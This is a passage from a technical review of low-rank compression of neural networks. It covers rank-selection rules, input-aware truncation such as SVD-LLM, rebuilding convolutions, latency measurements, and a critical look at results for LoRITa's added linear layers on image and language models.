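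### A two-layer example

As an example, two 10 by 10 layers have four non-zero singular values each. Layer A has 4, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8, and layer B has 20, 6, 4.5 and 3.8. The budget allows six singular values in total, which means storing 120 numbers instead of the original 200. Dividing each layer's values by its largest gives 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for A, and 1, 0.3, 0.225 and 0.19 for B. The errors below are shares of each layer's energy.

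| Rule | Rank of A | Rank of B | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, same rank for both | 3 | 3 | 16.7% | 3.1% |
| Global, undivided values | 2 | 4 | 38.4% | 0% |
| Global, divided values | 4 | 2 | 0% | 7.4% |

Local truncation removes a direction from A that is 70% as strong as A's strongest. Global truncation keeps that direction and removes two weaker ones from B. A 90% energy threshold also gives ranks of 4 for A and 2 for B. The effective ranks of A and B are 3.97 and 3.09, which round down to 3 and 3, the same ranks as local truncation.

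None of these rules uses any data. If the network's predictions depend heavily on the third direction of B, the global choice is worse, and the singular values would not show this.

### Removing parameters step by step

The third rule in Alkhouri and colleagues chooses what to remove by measuring the training loss directly. In each round, it takes each layer in turn, removes the smallest singular values until 500 parameters are gone, computes the loss, and restores the layer. It then makes the removal that gave the lowest loss and starts the next round. This takes earlier removals into account, unlike a rule that evaluates each layer in isolation.

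The computation adds up even though each loss uses only 120 training examples. Removing 160,000 parameters from a ResNet20 takes roughly 320 rounds. With about 20 layers to try per round, that is about 770,000 single-example evaluations, or about 15 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. When comparing against other compression methods, Alkhouri and colleagues truncate globally first and then switch to this rule, so it needs fewer rounds.

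The nominal 500 parameters per trial and the 120-image sample suit small networks better than large ones. In the widest layers of a ResNet18, whose unfolded kernels are 4,608 by 512 matrices, each singular value accounts for 5,120 parameters, so a trial removes about ten times the nominal amount. A sample of 120 images can cover at most 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so removing a direction that matters only for the other classes appears harmless. For ImageNet, a larger sample seems worth the extra computation.

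### Learning the ranks by gradient descent

Sundrani and colleagues replace the search with training. They decompose every linear layer of a finished language model except the output layer, and multiply each singular value by a mask entry that is close to 0 or 1. All the original weights stay fixed, and only the numbers that control the masks change. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with every singular value switched on, and with larger ones harder to switch off.
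2. Train the masks on 3,000 documents from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One term of the loss compares the model's internal activations with those of the original model, at the middle layer and just before the output layer. A second term pushes the mask entries down. A third penalises differences between neighbouring entries, so that the mask tends to keep unbroken runs of singular values.
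3. When the model reaches the target size, drop the second term, and stop 750 steps later.
4. Keep the singular values whose mask entry is above 0.5, and restore the full matrix wherever the low-rank form would save nothing.

They compared these masks with three other rules on four models. One rule keeps the same share of parameters in every layer. Another, called STRS, measures the effect of ten candidate compression rates on each layer while the rest of the model stays uncompressed, and uses the results to choose among them. The third, ARS, trains a small recurrent network to predict which singular values to keep, and normally needs fine-tuning afterwards. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over their five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, with 20% of the parameters removed and no fine-tuning.

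| Rule | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.9 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 56.7 |
| Same share per layer | 33.6 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 31.1 |
| STRS search | 41.7 | 46.9 | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| ARS network | 33.6 | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.7 |
| Learned masks | 44.4 | 51.6 | 37.3 | 45.4 |

The learned masks are best on all four models. But when truncation is mild and removes only 10% of the parameters, the simple search STRS averages within one percentage point of the masks on every model and is slightly ahead on two. Sundrani and colleagues' claim that their method consistently beats all earlier rules is therefore too strong.

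The masks removed the most from the early layers and from the query and key matrices, and removed little from the feedforward layers. They did not always keep the largest singular values. When 20% of Llama-2-7B was removed, masks that could keep any singular values did better on every benchmark than masks restricted to the largest ones.

These models were trained in the ordinary way, with no added layers. The rule for choosing ranks may matter less for a network whose matrices are already close to low rank. Giving every layer the same rank is still unlikely to be best for such a network, since Andriianov and colleagues found that effective rank varied substantially between layers even after training with a penalty on the singular values.

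### Truncation that takes account of the inputs

Plain truncation ignores how large the inputs are along each direction. Suppose a layer's two inputs typically have sizes 0.1 and 1, and the layer multiplies them by 2 and 1 respectively. Their contributions to the output then have sizes 0.2 and 1. Plain truncation to rank one keeps the first direction, because its singular value is larger, and loses the contribution of size 1. Keeping the second direction instead loses only 0.2, so the squared error is 25 times smaller.

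The best choice has an exact solution, which *LRCC* derives. Run some sample data through the network and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X. The outputs are Y = WX. Let Uᵣ hold the r main output directions of Y, meaning its first r left singular vectors. The truncated weight matrix is then

W̃ = UᵣUᵣᵀW,

stored as the thin matrices Uᵣ (m by r) and UᵣᵀW (r by n). To see why no other choice does better, note that any weight matrix of rank r produces outputs of rank at most r. The closest such matrix to Y is the ordinary truncation of Y, which equals UᵣUᵣᵀY, and W̃ produces exactly these outputs on the sample data.

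U can be computed without storing Y, which has a column for every sample input. The columns of U are the eigenvectors of the m by m matrix YYᵀ, which can be summed batch by batch. Forming YYᵀ squares the data, which amplifies rounding errors, so some methods use a different decomposition. U only has to be computed once for all ranks, because raising r by one just adds another of its columns.

SVD-LLM, a widely used compression method for language models, follows this principle. It rescales the weights using input statistics, so that the size of each singular value reflects the output error from dropping it. Andriianov and colleagues compared it with plain truncation on a 124-million-parameter language model that they had trained with a penalty on the singular values. The model's validation loss was 3.113 before compression. At about 1.4 times compression, plain truncation raised the loss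 by 0.036 and SVD-LLM raised it by 0.020. Accuracy on three downstream tasks barely differed.

Those differences are small, probably because training had already made the dropped singular values small. González-Martínez and Liu found that removing even a small fraction of a language model's parameters by plain truncation sharply worsened its predictions, and that SVD-LLM generally allowed stronger compression. Low-rank training and input-aware truncation work well together, since weight decay on the factors penalises the singular values of W and not those of WX.

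The solution is optimal only for one layer at a time and only on the sample data. Truncating early layers changes the inputs of later ones, and inputs unlike the sample may use directions that the truncation dropped. The formula also does not choose the ranks. *LRCC* tested SVD-LLM with and without the layer-by-layer ranks of another method, Swift-SVD, keeping 90% of the weights. With those ranks, average accuracy over seven tasks rose from 54.5% to 54.8% on Llama-2-7B and from 40.4% to 43.5% on Llama-3.2-1B. How much uneven ranks help therefore depends on the model and on the rule that sets them.

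### What fine-tuning repairs

Truncation slightly changes every layer's outputs, and the errors accumulate because each layer was fitted to the exact outputs of the one before. Fine-tuning the thin matrices adapts the layers to one another's changed outputs, and can also turn the r retained directions toward more useful ones. The inner width r still caps the rank, so if a layer needs more than r directions, fine-tuning can redistribute the resulting error but not eliminate it.

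Results from Sundrani and colleagues give a rough idea of how much accuracy fine-tuning restores after compression. They compressed two models with SVD-LLM to 80% of their parameters, then fine-tuned each of the two sets of thin matrices for one pass over the Alpaca instruction data. Average accuracy over the same five benchmarks rose from 33.2% to 41.7% on Llama-2-7B and from 43.0% to 49.2% on Llama-2-13B, which is about half of the accuracy lost to compression. Some of this gain may come from the instruction data itself rather than from undoing the effects of compression.

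The learned masks reached 44.4% and 51.6% without fine-tuning, so choosing good ranks helped more here than a round of fine-tuning with poor ones. A model with well-chosen ranks can also be fine-tuned.

When Alkhouri and colleagues compared their convolutional networks with other compression methods, they fine-tuned the networks for one round after truncation, while most of the other methods used several rounds. The accuracies in that comparison therefore reflect the combined effect of truncation and fine-tuning.

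### Rebuilding a convolution

A k by k convolution with c input and m output channels unfolds into a k²c by m matrix, as in training. Truncation writes this matrix as a k²c by r matrix L times an r by m matrix. Each column of L has k²c entries, which fold back into one k by k filter over all c input channels. The rebuilt layer therefore has two parts:

1. A k by k convolution with r filters, which keeps the original stride and padding and has no bias.
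2. A 1 by 1 convolution from r to m channels, which combines the r results at each pixel and adds the original bias.

No activation function or normalisation goes between them. For a 3 by 3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels, the number of weights is:

| Form | First convolution | Second convolution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 589,824 | – | 589,824 |
| Rank 230 | 529,920 | 58,880 | 588,800 |
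| Rank 128 | 294,912 | 32,768 | 327,680 |
| Rank 64 | 147,456 | 16,384 | 163,840 |

Each unit of rank adds 2,304 + 256 = 2,560 weights, so the break-even rank is 589,824/2,560, or about 230, out of a maximum of 256. This layer therefore starts to shrink once it drops about a tenth of its singular values, whereas a square matrix has to drop half. The 384 by 192 type of unfolding that Khodak and colleagues use would turn the same kernel into a 768 by 768 matrix, whose break-even rank is 384, half the maximum.

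For the same reason, the share of singular values kept, which Alkhouri and colleagues plot in many of their results, differs from the share of parameters kept. Keeping a quarter of the singular values leaves 28% of the parameters in this convolution but 50% in a square layer.

Alkhouri and colleagues give the computation for the rebuilt convolution as proportional to k²cr, which leaves out the rm operations per pixel in the 1 by 1 step. At rank 64, the omitted step is a tenth of the total. The omitted share is much larger for layers that are already 1 by 1 convolutions. One that expands 64 channels to 256 has 16,384 weights, and its low-rank version has 64r weights in the first step and 256r in the second. Under the stated formula, the low-rank version needs less computation at every rank below 256, but with both steps counted, the break-even rank is about 51.

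### Fewer parameters, fewer operations, less time

Compression papers report savings in parameters, FLOPs, and latency, which is the time the model takes to produce its output. Truncating a fully connected layer reduces its parameters and FLOPs by the same factor. In a convolutional network the two savings can differ, because each weight is applied at every position in the image. A standard ResNet has early 3 by 3 convolutions with 64 channels on maps of 56 by 56 pixels, and later ones with 512 channels on maps of 7 by 7. Each of these layers needs about 116 million multiplications per image, but the later ones have 64 times as many weights. Truncating early layers therefore saves mostly arithmetic, while truncating late layers saves mostly storage. Alkhouri and colleagues removed 94.6% of the parameters and 84.8% of the FLOPs from one VGG16, but they did not measure latency.

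Latency depends on more than arithmetic. A low-rank replacement takes two matrix multiplications where the dense layer took one, so the GPU has to launch a second program, write an intermediate result to memory and read it back. For a 1,280 by 1,280 layer at rank 256, the arithmetic falls to 40% of the original, but memory traffic for the layer's inputs and outputs rises. The dense layer reads 1,280 numbers and writes 1,280 for each input vector. The thin layers also write and read 256 intermediate numbers, which increases this traffic by 20%. Sundrani and colleagues point out that a single fused program for both multiplications could avoid much of the overhead.

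Andriianov and colleagues found that compression reduced model size more than it increased speed. Their language model with 500 million parameters, trained with a penalty on the singular values, became 1.89 times smaller and ran 1.18 times faster when they accepted a 4% increase in validation loss. With an increase of about 2%, it ran 1.09 times faster. They measured these speeds on a single GPU with a batch size of 256, using ranks that were multiples of 16. At small batch sizes, the low-rank models were no faster than the dense ones.

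The speedup is much smaller than the reduction in size, even allowing for the embeddings and output layer, which are not truncated. The model's 22 blocks hold about 447 million of its 511 million weights. Multiplying by the weight matrices should take 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer operations, depending on whether the compression figure counts the embeddings. The rest of the difference comes from the extra kernel launches and memory traffic, and from work that truncation does not reduce, such as comparing tokens in the attention layers.

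Generating text for a single user is different because each step processes one token and most of the time goes into reading weights from memory. *LRCC* reports latencies for this setting on an NVIDIA GB10, a small desktop system, using low-rank versions of two Llama models with fixed ranks. The table gives milliseconds per token on text from the PIQA benchmark for the larger model and the BoolQ benchmark for the smaller one.

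| Block weights kept | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67.0 | 15.4 |
| 80% | 60.4 | 16.4 |
| 70% | 54.3 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 41.9 | 13.4 |
| 30% | 29.4 | 11.6 |

Cutting the larger model from 90% to 30% of its block weights, a factor of three, makes it 2.3 times faster. The same cut makes the smaller model only 1.3 times faster, because fixed overhead such as launching programs takes up a larger share of its running time. Cutting the smaller model from 90% to 80% slows it down. One likely reason is that more layers stay dense at 90% and each need only one multiplication.

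These measurements compare low-rank models with each other, not with the dense originals, so they do not contradict Andriianov and colleagues' finding that small batches brought no gain. Matrix size probably matters too. Llama-2-7B's matrices are at least 4,096 wide, compared with 1,280 in the 500-million-parameter model, so reading fewer weights saves more time per launch.

The break-even rank is too high a cutoff when the goal is speed, because a layer just below it does almost as much arithmetic as before and needs a second kernel launch. It is safer to time both forms of each layer on the intended hardware and batch size, and to keep the dense form unless the factored one is clearly faster. If the goal is to save memory, the parameter count is enough to choose between them.

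## How much compression has been measured

Small image classifiers trained with added linear layers and then truncated have been 1.1 to 2.5 times smaller than ordinarily trained ones truncated to about the same accuracy. Truncation accounts for most of the total reduction in size. The advantage of the added layers is largest immediately after truncation, and retraining removes much of it. Other research groups have had mixed results with the method.

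### Speech recognition in 2017

In an early test at Baidu, Kliegl, Goyal and colleagues (2017) compressed a speech recogniser for phones and other small devices (*Trace norm regularization and faster inference for embedded speech recognition RNNs*). Three recurrent layers and one fully connected layer held most of its weights. A recurrent layer processes the audio step by step, multiplying each new input by one set of matrices and its own previous output by another. The researchers trained the recogniser on about 80 hours of speech from the Wall Street Journal corpus.

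Kliegl and colleagues replaced each large matrix with two full-width factors and trained for 40 passes through the data with weight decay on both. They then multiplied the factors together, truncated the products, and trained the resulting thin matrices for another 40 passes without decay. They did the same with ordinary single matrices and searched just as thoroughly for the best decay settings, which gave them a more careful baseline than many later comparisons have.

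To measure how concentrated the singular values were, they used

ν = (‖W‖∗/‖W‖ − 1) / (√d − 1),

where ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm, ‖W‖ the Frobenius norm and d the smaller side of the matrix. It is 0 for a matrix of rank one and 1 when all the singular values are equal. For a 4 by 4 matrix with singular values 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, ν is 0.6. Decay on the factors lowered ν far more than decay on single matrices. At a given character error rate, the factored networks also needed a much lower rank to hold 90% of a matrix's energy. Very strong ordinary decay lowered ν too, but at the cost of relatively high error rates.

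After the second round of training, this advantage had almost disappeared. On this task, the best small models had similar error rates at similar sizes, whether the decay had acted on factors or on single matrices. Good decay settings still mattered, and small models that started from a network trained without any decay were clearly worse.

The factors did help when truncation came early. Kliegl and colleagues fixed the final size at 3 million parameters and the total training at 80 passes, and varied when they truncated. Before truncation, the ordinary network had 21.7 million parameters and the factored one 29.8 million. Truncating after 15 passes barely changed the factored network's error rate, while the ordinary network's jumped and then recovered. With truncation at 15 passes or later, the factored network also ended with a slightly lower error rate.

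They estimate that training time is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. By this estimate, truncating after 15 passes instead of 40 halves the factored run's training time, but an ordinary run on the same schedule still takes about a fifth less time. Multiplying the factors together before applying them, as González-Martínez and Liu do, should remove most of that difference.

Kliegl and colleagues also compared ways of grouping matrices for factorisation. Each of their recurrent layers has three matrices for the new input and three for the previous output. Factoring all six separately, with 80% of the energy kept, gave a model with 16.4 million parameters and a character error rate of 10.1%. Stacking each group of three into one matrix gave 13.7 million parameters and an error rate of 9.7%. This gives some support for factoring the query, key and value matrices of an attention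 layer together, although attention layers may behave differently.

Kliegl and colleagues shrank a production speech recogniser from 115.5 million parameters to 14.9 million, while its word error rate rose only from 8.78% to 9.25%. They built the smaller models from pretrained ones before they had developed the two-factor method, so these reductions, the largest in their paper, are not evidence for added layers.

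### LoRITa without fine-tuning

For LoRITa, Alkhouri and colleagues began by truncating trained networks without any retraining. These are the clearest results they give:

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Added layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fully connected layers, MNIST | No loss with about 22% of singular values kept | No loss with 15% kept (N = 3) |
| VGG13, CIFAR-100 | Loses 60 points with 20% kept | Loses nearly 5 points with 20% kept (N = 2) |
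| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy starts to fall at 15% kept | Accuracy holds at 5% kept (N = 3) |

The MNIST result is modest. Most of the layers are square (96 by 96), so the two networks keep about 30% and 44% of the parameters in those layers. "No loss" is also measured against each network's own starting accuracy, so the ordinary network could lose 0.6 points and still match the three-factor one.

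The VGG13 result is much stronger, because the two networks had similar accuracy before truncation, 67.8% and 68.6%. After truncation, the ordinary network classified about 8% of the images correctly and the two-factor network about 64%. Truncation does compress this network's widest convolutions, since keeping 20% of their singular values means keeping about 22% of their weights.

Without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the vision transformers reached only 70% to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 92% for the convolutional networks. With augmentation, their accuracy rose to between 85% and 87%, and two factors still gave lower ranks than ordinary training. Alkhouri and colleagues put factors only in the attention modules, so keeping 5% of the singular values does not shrink the whole network to a tenth of its size.

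### LoRITa after fine-tuning

Alkhouri and colleagues then compressed two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, ResNet20 (originally 0.27 million parameters) and VGG16 (originally 14.73 million), using global truncation, step-by-step removal and one round of fine-tuning. The table shows most of their results as percentages.

| Network | Factors | Accuracy before | Final accuracy | FLOPs removed | Parameters removed |
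|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | N = 1 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 57.2 | 64.2 |
| ResNet20 | N = 1 | 92.3 | 90.0 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| ResNet20 | N = 2 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 |
| ResNet20 | N = 2 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 63.6 | 67.9 |
| ResNet20 | N = 3 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 54.7 | 61.0 |
| ResNet20 | N = 3 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 63.2 | 71.0 |
| VGG16 | N = 1 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 81.8 | 92.1 |
| VGG16 | N = 1 | 93.8 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 93.7 |
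| VGG16 | N = 2 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| VGG16 | N = 2 | 94.1 | 92.0 | 88.3 | 96.5 |
| VGG16 | N = 3 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 95.5 |
| VGG16 | N = 3 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 87.7 | 96.8 |
| VGG16 | N = 3 | 93.6 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 97.6 |

Some of the published counts and percentages are inconsistent. The second N = 2 row for ResNet20 repeats the FLOP count from the row above it, and the last N = 3 row for VGG16 repeats a parameter count. These are probably copying errors, because both networks shrank by every other measure. For these two entries, the table above uses the published percentages. In two N = 1 rows, the percentage differs from the count by more than rounding can explain, so the table uses a percentage recomputed from the count.

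### How much the added layers contribute

Comparing networks of nearly equal final accuracy separates the effect of the added layers from that of truncation. At about 92% accuracy, truncation and fine-tuning shrink an ordinarily trained VGG16 from 14.73 million parameters to 1.16 million, or almost 13-fold. If the network is trained with two factors instead, the same steps leave 0.51 million parameters, and with three they leave 0.47 million. The added layers therefore make the compressed network a further 2.3 to 2.5 times smaller and reduce its arithmetic by another third.

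Added linear layers contribute much less to compression on ResNet20. At about 90% accuracy, the network trained without them shrinks from 0.27 million parameters to 0.096 million, making it 2.8 times smaller. Training each weight matrix as a product of two matrices reduces this to 0.086 million, and using three reduces it to 0.078 million, which is 1.1 to 1.2 times smaller again. ResNet20 is already a small network and probably has fewer directions that can be removed without losing accuracy.

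The gain also looks small when measured as accuracy at equal size. With 86.4% of its FLOPs removed, VGG16 reaches 92.6% accuracy with three factors and 91.2% with ordinary training. On ResNet20, interpolating between the published sizes gives an advantage of 0.4 to 0.9 points. These gaps are much smaller than the 55-point gap on VGG13. Fine-tuning is probably the main reason they are smaller, since it can recover much of the accuracy that an ordinary network loses to truncation, though the data sets and truncation rules also differ. The speech results follow the same pattern.

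Even these smaller gains are uncertain. Alkhouri and colleagues don't report variation between runs, and differences of half a point on CIFAR-10 can easily arise by chance. They say they truncated the ordinary networks in the same way, but mention the round of fine-tuning only for the networks with added layers. If the ordinary networks (the N = 1 rows) were not fine-tuned, the added layers contributed less than these gains suggest. The ordinary networks also used the weight decay that gave the best accuracy before truncation, and stronger decay might have made them easier to compress.

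Networks with two and three factors reach similar final accuracy on CIFAR-10. In one pair of VGG16 runs that each removed 95.5% of the parameters, two factors reached 92.8% and three reached 92.6%. Alkhouri and colleagues say that three factors (N = 3) do better on average for a given drop in accuracy. But the three-factor networks start with accuracy 0.5 to 0.7 points lower, which makes their drops look smaller, so the results do not show that three factors are better than two.

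### Comparison with other compression methods

Alkhouri and colleagues compared LoRITa mainly with structured pruning, which removes whole filters or parts of filters from a convolutional network. They took most of the results for the other methods from a 2023 survey by He and Xiao instead of running those methods themselves, so training recipes and starting accuracies differ. Most of the other methods also had more fine-tuning, which puts LoRITa at a disadvantage.

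On VGG16, no competing method in the comparison beats any of LoRITa's results on accuracy, FLOPs and parameters at once. LCNN, a low-rank method that computes a singular value decomposition of every matrix at each training iteration, reached 92.7% accuracy with 85.5% of the FLOPs and 91.1% of the parameters removed. Two-factor LoRITa reached 92.8% with 87.2% and 95.5% removed, and needed no decompositions during training.

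On ResNet20, the best competing methods perform about as well as LoRITa. Hinge, which combines pruning with low-rank decomposition, reached 91.8% accuracy after removing 54.5% of the FLOPs and 55.5% of the parameters. Two-factor LoRITa reached 91.6% at almost the same size. LCNN's accuracies before and after compression, 91.25% and 90.13%, differ by 1.12 points, but its published drop is 0.12 points, which makes it look exceptional.

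A summary table in the paper makes LoRITa look stronger than this because it lists reductions in size without accuracy. For VGG16, the table uses LoRITa's most heavily truncated network, which has 91.2% accuracy, while the networks for LCNN and PFP, a filter-pruning method, have 92.7% and 92.4%.

ImageNet is a harder test, and LoRITa does worse on it. The comparison methods are SOKS, which searches for the best kernel shapes and prunes strips of filters, and two other pruning methods, SCOP and ABP. The SCOP results are for the stronger of its two published compression levels.

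| Network | Method | Accuracy before | Final accuracy | FLOPs removed | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | SOKS | 70.4 | 69.2 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| ResNet18 | SCOP | 69.8 | 68.6 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| ResNet18 | LoRITa, N = 2 | 69.2 | 68.1 | 40.3 | 42.9 |
| ResNet18 | ABP | 70.3 | 67.8 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| ResNet18 | LoRITa, N = 3 | 67.8 | 66.5 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| ResNet34 | SOKS | 74.0 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 48.3 |
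| ResNet34 | SCOP | 73.3 | 72.6 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| ResNet34 | ABP | 73.9 | 72.2 | 47.5 | 50.7 |
| ResNet34 | LoRITa, N = 2 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 47.5 | 48.1 |

SOKS beats two-factor LoRITa on all three measures for both networks, and SCOP does so on ResNet18. On ResNet34, LoRITa has the smallest accuracy drop, 0.14 points, but the lowest final accuracy, because its starting accuracy is more than a point below every rival's. Someone choosing a compressed model would care about the final accuracy. The three-factor ResNet18 has the largest share of parameters removed in its group and the lowest accuracy.

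There are no N = 1 results for ImageNet, so these figures cannot show whether the added layers helped there. The layers may have improved compressibility while a weaker training recipe hid the benefit.

### Tests by other groups

Alkhouri and colleagues published these results in 2024. Their largest ImageNet network, ResNet34, has only 21.8 million parameters. Two later papers tested LoRITa independently, but both propose a rival penalty on singular values, so the researchers had less reason to tune LoRITa well.

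In *Q3R*, Ghosh, Nguyen and Kümmerle (2025) trained vision transformers from scratch for 100 passes through the data and truncated them without fine-tuning. The table shows accuracies in per cent. For each number of factors, it uses the decay setting that did best with 40% of the parameters kept.

| Network and regularised layers | Factors | Not truncated | 40% kept | 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
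| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10, attention and feedforward | N = 1 | 68.4 | 15.2 | 12.1 |
| | N = 2 | 71.4 | 45.2 | 21.3 |
| | N = 3 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 50.4 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10, attention only | N = 1 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 54.3 |
| | N = 2 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 25.9 |
| | N = 3 | 74.6 | 63.9 | 50.7 |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100, attention only | N = 1 | 46.9 | 43.3 | 39.1 |
| | N = 2 | 40.2 | 30.4 | 14.0 |
| | N = 3 | 41.0 | 32.7 | 23.8 |

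The first group strongly supports added layers. At 40% of the parameters, the ordinary network is close to chance accuracy for ten classes, while the three-factor network loses only about 5 points. The three-factor network also nearly matches the best result of Ghosh and colleagues' own method at that size, 68.7%. At 20%, their method is well ahead, with 65.5%.

The results for attention alone are much less favourable. On ViT-Tiny, three factors are slightly better than ordinary training with 40% kept and worse with 20%, while two factors are worse at both sizes. These comparisons may be unreliable, because Ghosh and colleagues' single-factor LoRITa runs should behave like ordinary training but do so only before truncation. Their accuracy is 69% to 71% before truncation and 11% to 16% with 40% kept, while the ordinary network still has 61.7% at that size. The single-factor runs may have used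 different decay settings or a different truncation procedure. If the procedure differed, the two-factor and three-factor results are affected too.

On ViT-Base, the factored networks are worse than ordinarily trained ones even before truncation, and the gap widens as more is removed. Part of the reason may be that the weight decay was too weak. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 changed the accuracy of the three-factor network with 20% kept by only 0.2 points. If the optimiser applied decay separately from the gradient step, as AdamW does, and used batches of 128, decay alone would have shrunk the weights by at most a third over the whole run, even at the higher setting. That would explain why λ had so little effect, but not why adding factors made the network worse than ordinary training did.

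In the other test, González-Martínez and Liu (2026) trained LoRITa with two factors on ImageNet. It was relatively weak in most runs that continued training an existing network, but more effective when they trained ResNet-18 from scratch. Neither paper tested added linear layers on a language model, which Alkhouri and colleagues left to future work.

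## When added linear layers improve accuracy and when they harm it

Added linear layers change a network's accuracy even without truncation. They have raised accuracy by as much as 6.5 percentage points on a small image classifier, but by almost nothing on ResNets of 18 layers or more. They lower accuracy when there are too many of them or when the task needs high-rank weights. Low rank explains part of this pattern and easier training probably explains another part, but few experiments separate the two.

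### Small image classifiers

Huh and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They replaced each chosen layer with two, four or eight factors and tuned the learning rate for every version. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Factors | Layers expanded | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | None | 86.9 | 57.0 |
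| N = 2 | Fully connected | 87.1 | 58.4 |
| N = 2 | Convolutional | 87.8 | 61.0 |
| N = 2 | All | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| N = 4 | Fully connected | 87.3 | 59.7 |
| N = 4 | Convolutional | 89.1 | 61.3 |
| N = 4 | All | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| N = 8 | Fully connected | 85.9 | 58.8 |
| N = 8 | Convolutional | 88.5 | 61.6 |
| N = 8 | All | 88.0 | 61.5 |

Four factors give the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100, and two do as well as four on CIFAR-10. Eight factors give a smaller gain on both datasets, and when only the fully connected layers are expanded, they do worse on CIFAR-10 than ordinary training. The paper's text attributes gains of 6.3 and 2.8 points to fourfold expansion, but its tables list those gains under two factors combined with an extra penalty.

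These are the best test accuracies reached at any point in training, which amounts to using the test data to decide when to stop and inflates the figure in every row. The baseline is also weak, since the ordinary VGG13 that Alkhouri and colleagues trained reached 67.8% on CIFAR-100. The work dates from 2021 to 2023 and covers only convolutional networks.

On ImageNet, using two factors per layer raised the accuracy of AlexNet, which has eight layers, from 57.3% to 59.1%. ResNet10 rose from 62.8% to 63.7%, and ResNet18 from 67.3% to 67.7%. ResNet34 and deeper networks did not gain. The text describes these expanded networks as worse, while a table caption states only that they did not improve noticeably. González-Martínez and Liu's two-factor ResNet-18 beat its single-matrix counterpart by 1.1 points at the same weight decay, so the gain on that network may be slightly larger than 0.4 points.

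Huh and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to depth. They argue that a deep network already favours low rank, so adding more matrices penalises rank too heavily. But the ResNets also have normalisation layers and skip connections, which AlexNet and the six-layer network lack, and both make training easier. If added linear layers help mainly by making training easier, they would help a ResNet less, whatever its depth.

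### Compact networks

The SmallNets that Guo and colleagues expanded have only about 70,000 parameters. The table compares ordinary training with Expand-CL, which adds 1 by 1 convolutions, and Expand-CK, which stacks 3 by 3 kernels. The numbers are accuracies in per cent, except for the object detector YOLO-LITE, which is scored by mean average precision, the usual measure for detection.

| Network and data | Ordinary | Expand-CL | Expand-CK |
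|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNet, 3 by 3 kernels, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 74.0 | – |
| SmallNet, 3 by 3 kernels, CIFAR-100 | 40.4 | 40.9 | – |
| SmallNet, 7 by 7 kernels, CIFAR-10 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 80.3 |
| SmallNet, 7 by 7 kernels, CIFAR-100 | 46.6 | 46.9 | 48.6 |
| YOLO-LITE, PASCAL VOC 2007 | 27.3 | 31.0 | – |
| AlexNet, 128 final channels, ImageNet | 46.7 | – | 49.7 |
| AlexNet, 256 final channels, ImageNet | 54.1 | – | 55.5 |
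| AlexNet, 512 final channels, ImageNet | 58.4 | – | 58.8 |

The SmallNet results vary by 0.2 to 0.7 points between runs. Most of the Expand-CL gains on SmallNet are within this noise, but the Expand-CK gains are larger. On AlexNet, the gain falls from 2.9 points to 0.4 as the network widens. The number of layers stays the same, so depth cannot explain this decline.

Expand-CK also starts training with kernels concentrated on their centres, which multiplying matrices does not do. When three 3 by 3 kernels combine into one 7 by 7 kernel, 49 combinations of positions contribute to the central weight but only one contributes to each corner. This concentration is a sensible assumption about images whatever the rank, so Expand-CK is poor evidence of how the kind of factors used in compression affect accuracy.

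Guo and colleagues tested the closest match to those factors, the version that expands only fully connected layers, on a slightly larger SmallNet. They tried four kernel sizes and three expansion rates, and CIFAR-100 accuracy fell in all twelve cases, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Huh and colleagues saw gains from the same change on their own network. One possible reason for the difference is that Guo and colleagues' layer has only 64 units, which leaves few directions to spare when there are 100 classes.

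Initial weights made a large difference in some cases. Guo and colleagues first trained the expanded network with activation functions between the added layers, then removed the functions and continued training from the same weights. This raised YOLO-LITE's score from 31.0 to 35.1. They did not use this method on ImageNet or on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, because the expanded network with activation functions was no better there than the one without them.

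### Accuracy in networks meant for compression

For compression, the added layers don't need to improve accuracy, as long as they don't reduce it. Alkhouri and colleagues compared two-factor networks with ordinary ones in 13 settings before truncation. Accuracy rose in seven and fell in six, with changes from −0.9 to +1.4 points. With three factors, the changes were between −0.9 and +1.0 points, including the small loss on MNIST. Because they tuned weight decay to keep the accuracies close, these results show that careful tuning can limit the loss of accuracy, but not that the loss is always small. In Ghosh and colleagues' test, the factored ViT-Base networks were 6 to 7 points less accurate than the ordinary one.

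Factors may help less when training uses data augmentation, because augmentation already reduces overfitting and may leave less for the factors to prevent. Alkhouri and colleagues tested a vision transformer with eight layers and eight attention heads both with and without augmentation. Two factors raised its accuracy from 70.5% to 71.9% without augmentation but lowered it from 86.5% to 85.7% with augmentation. The other transformers fit this pattern only loosely, since one of the three trained with augmentation gained 1.1 points.

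### Fewer directions to fit noise

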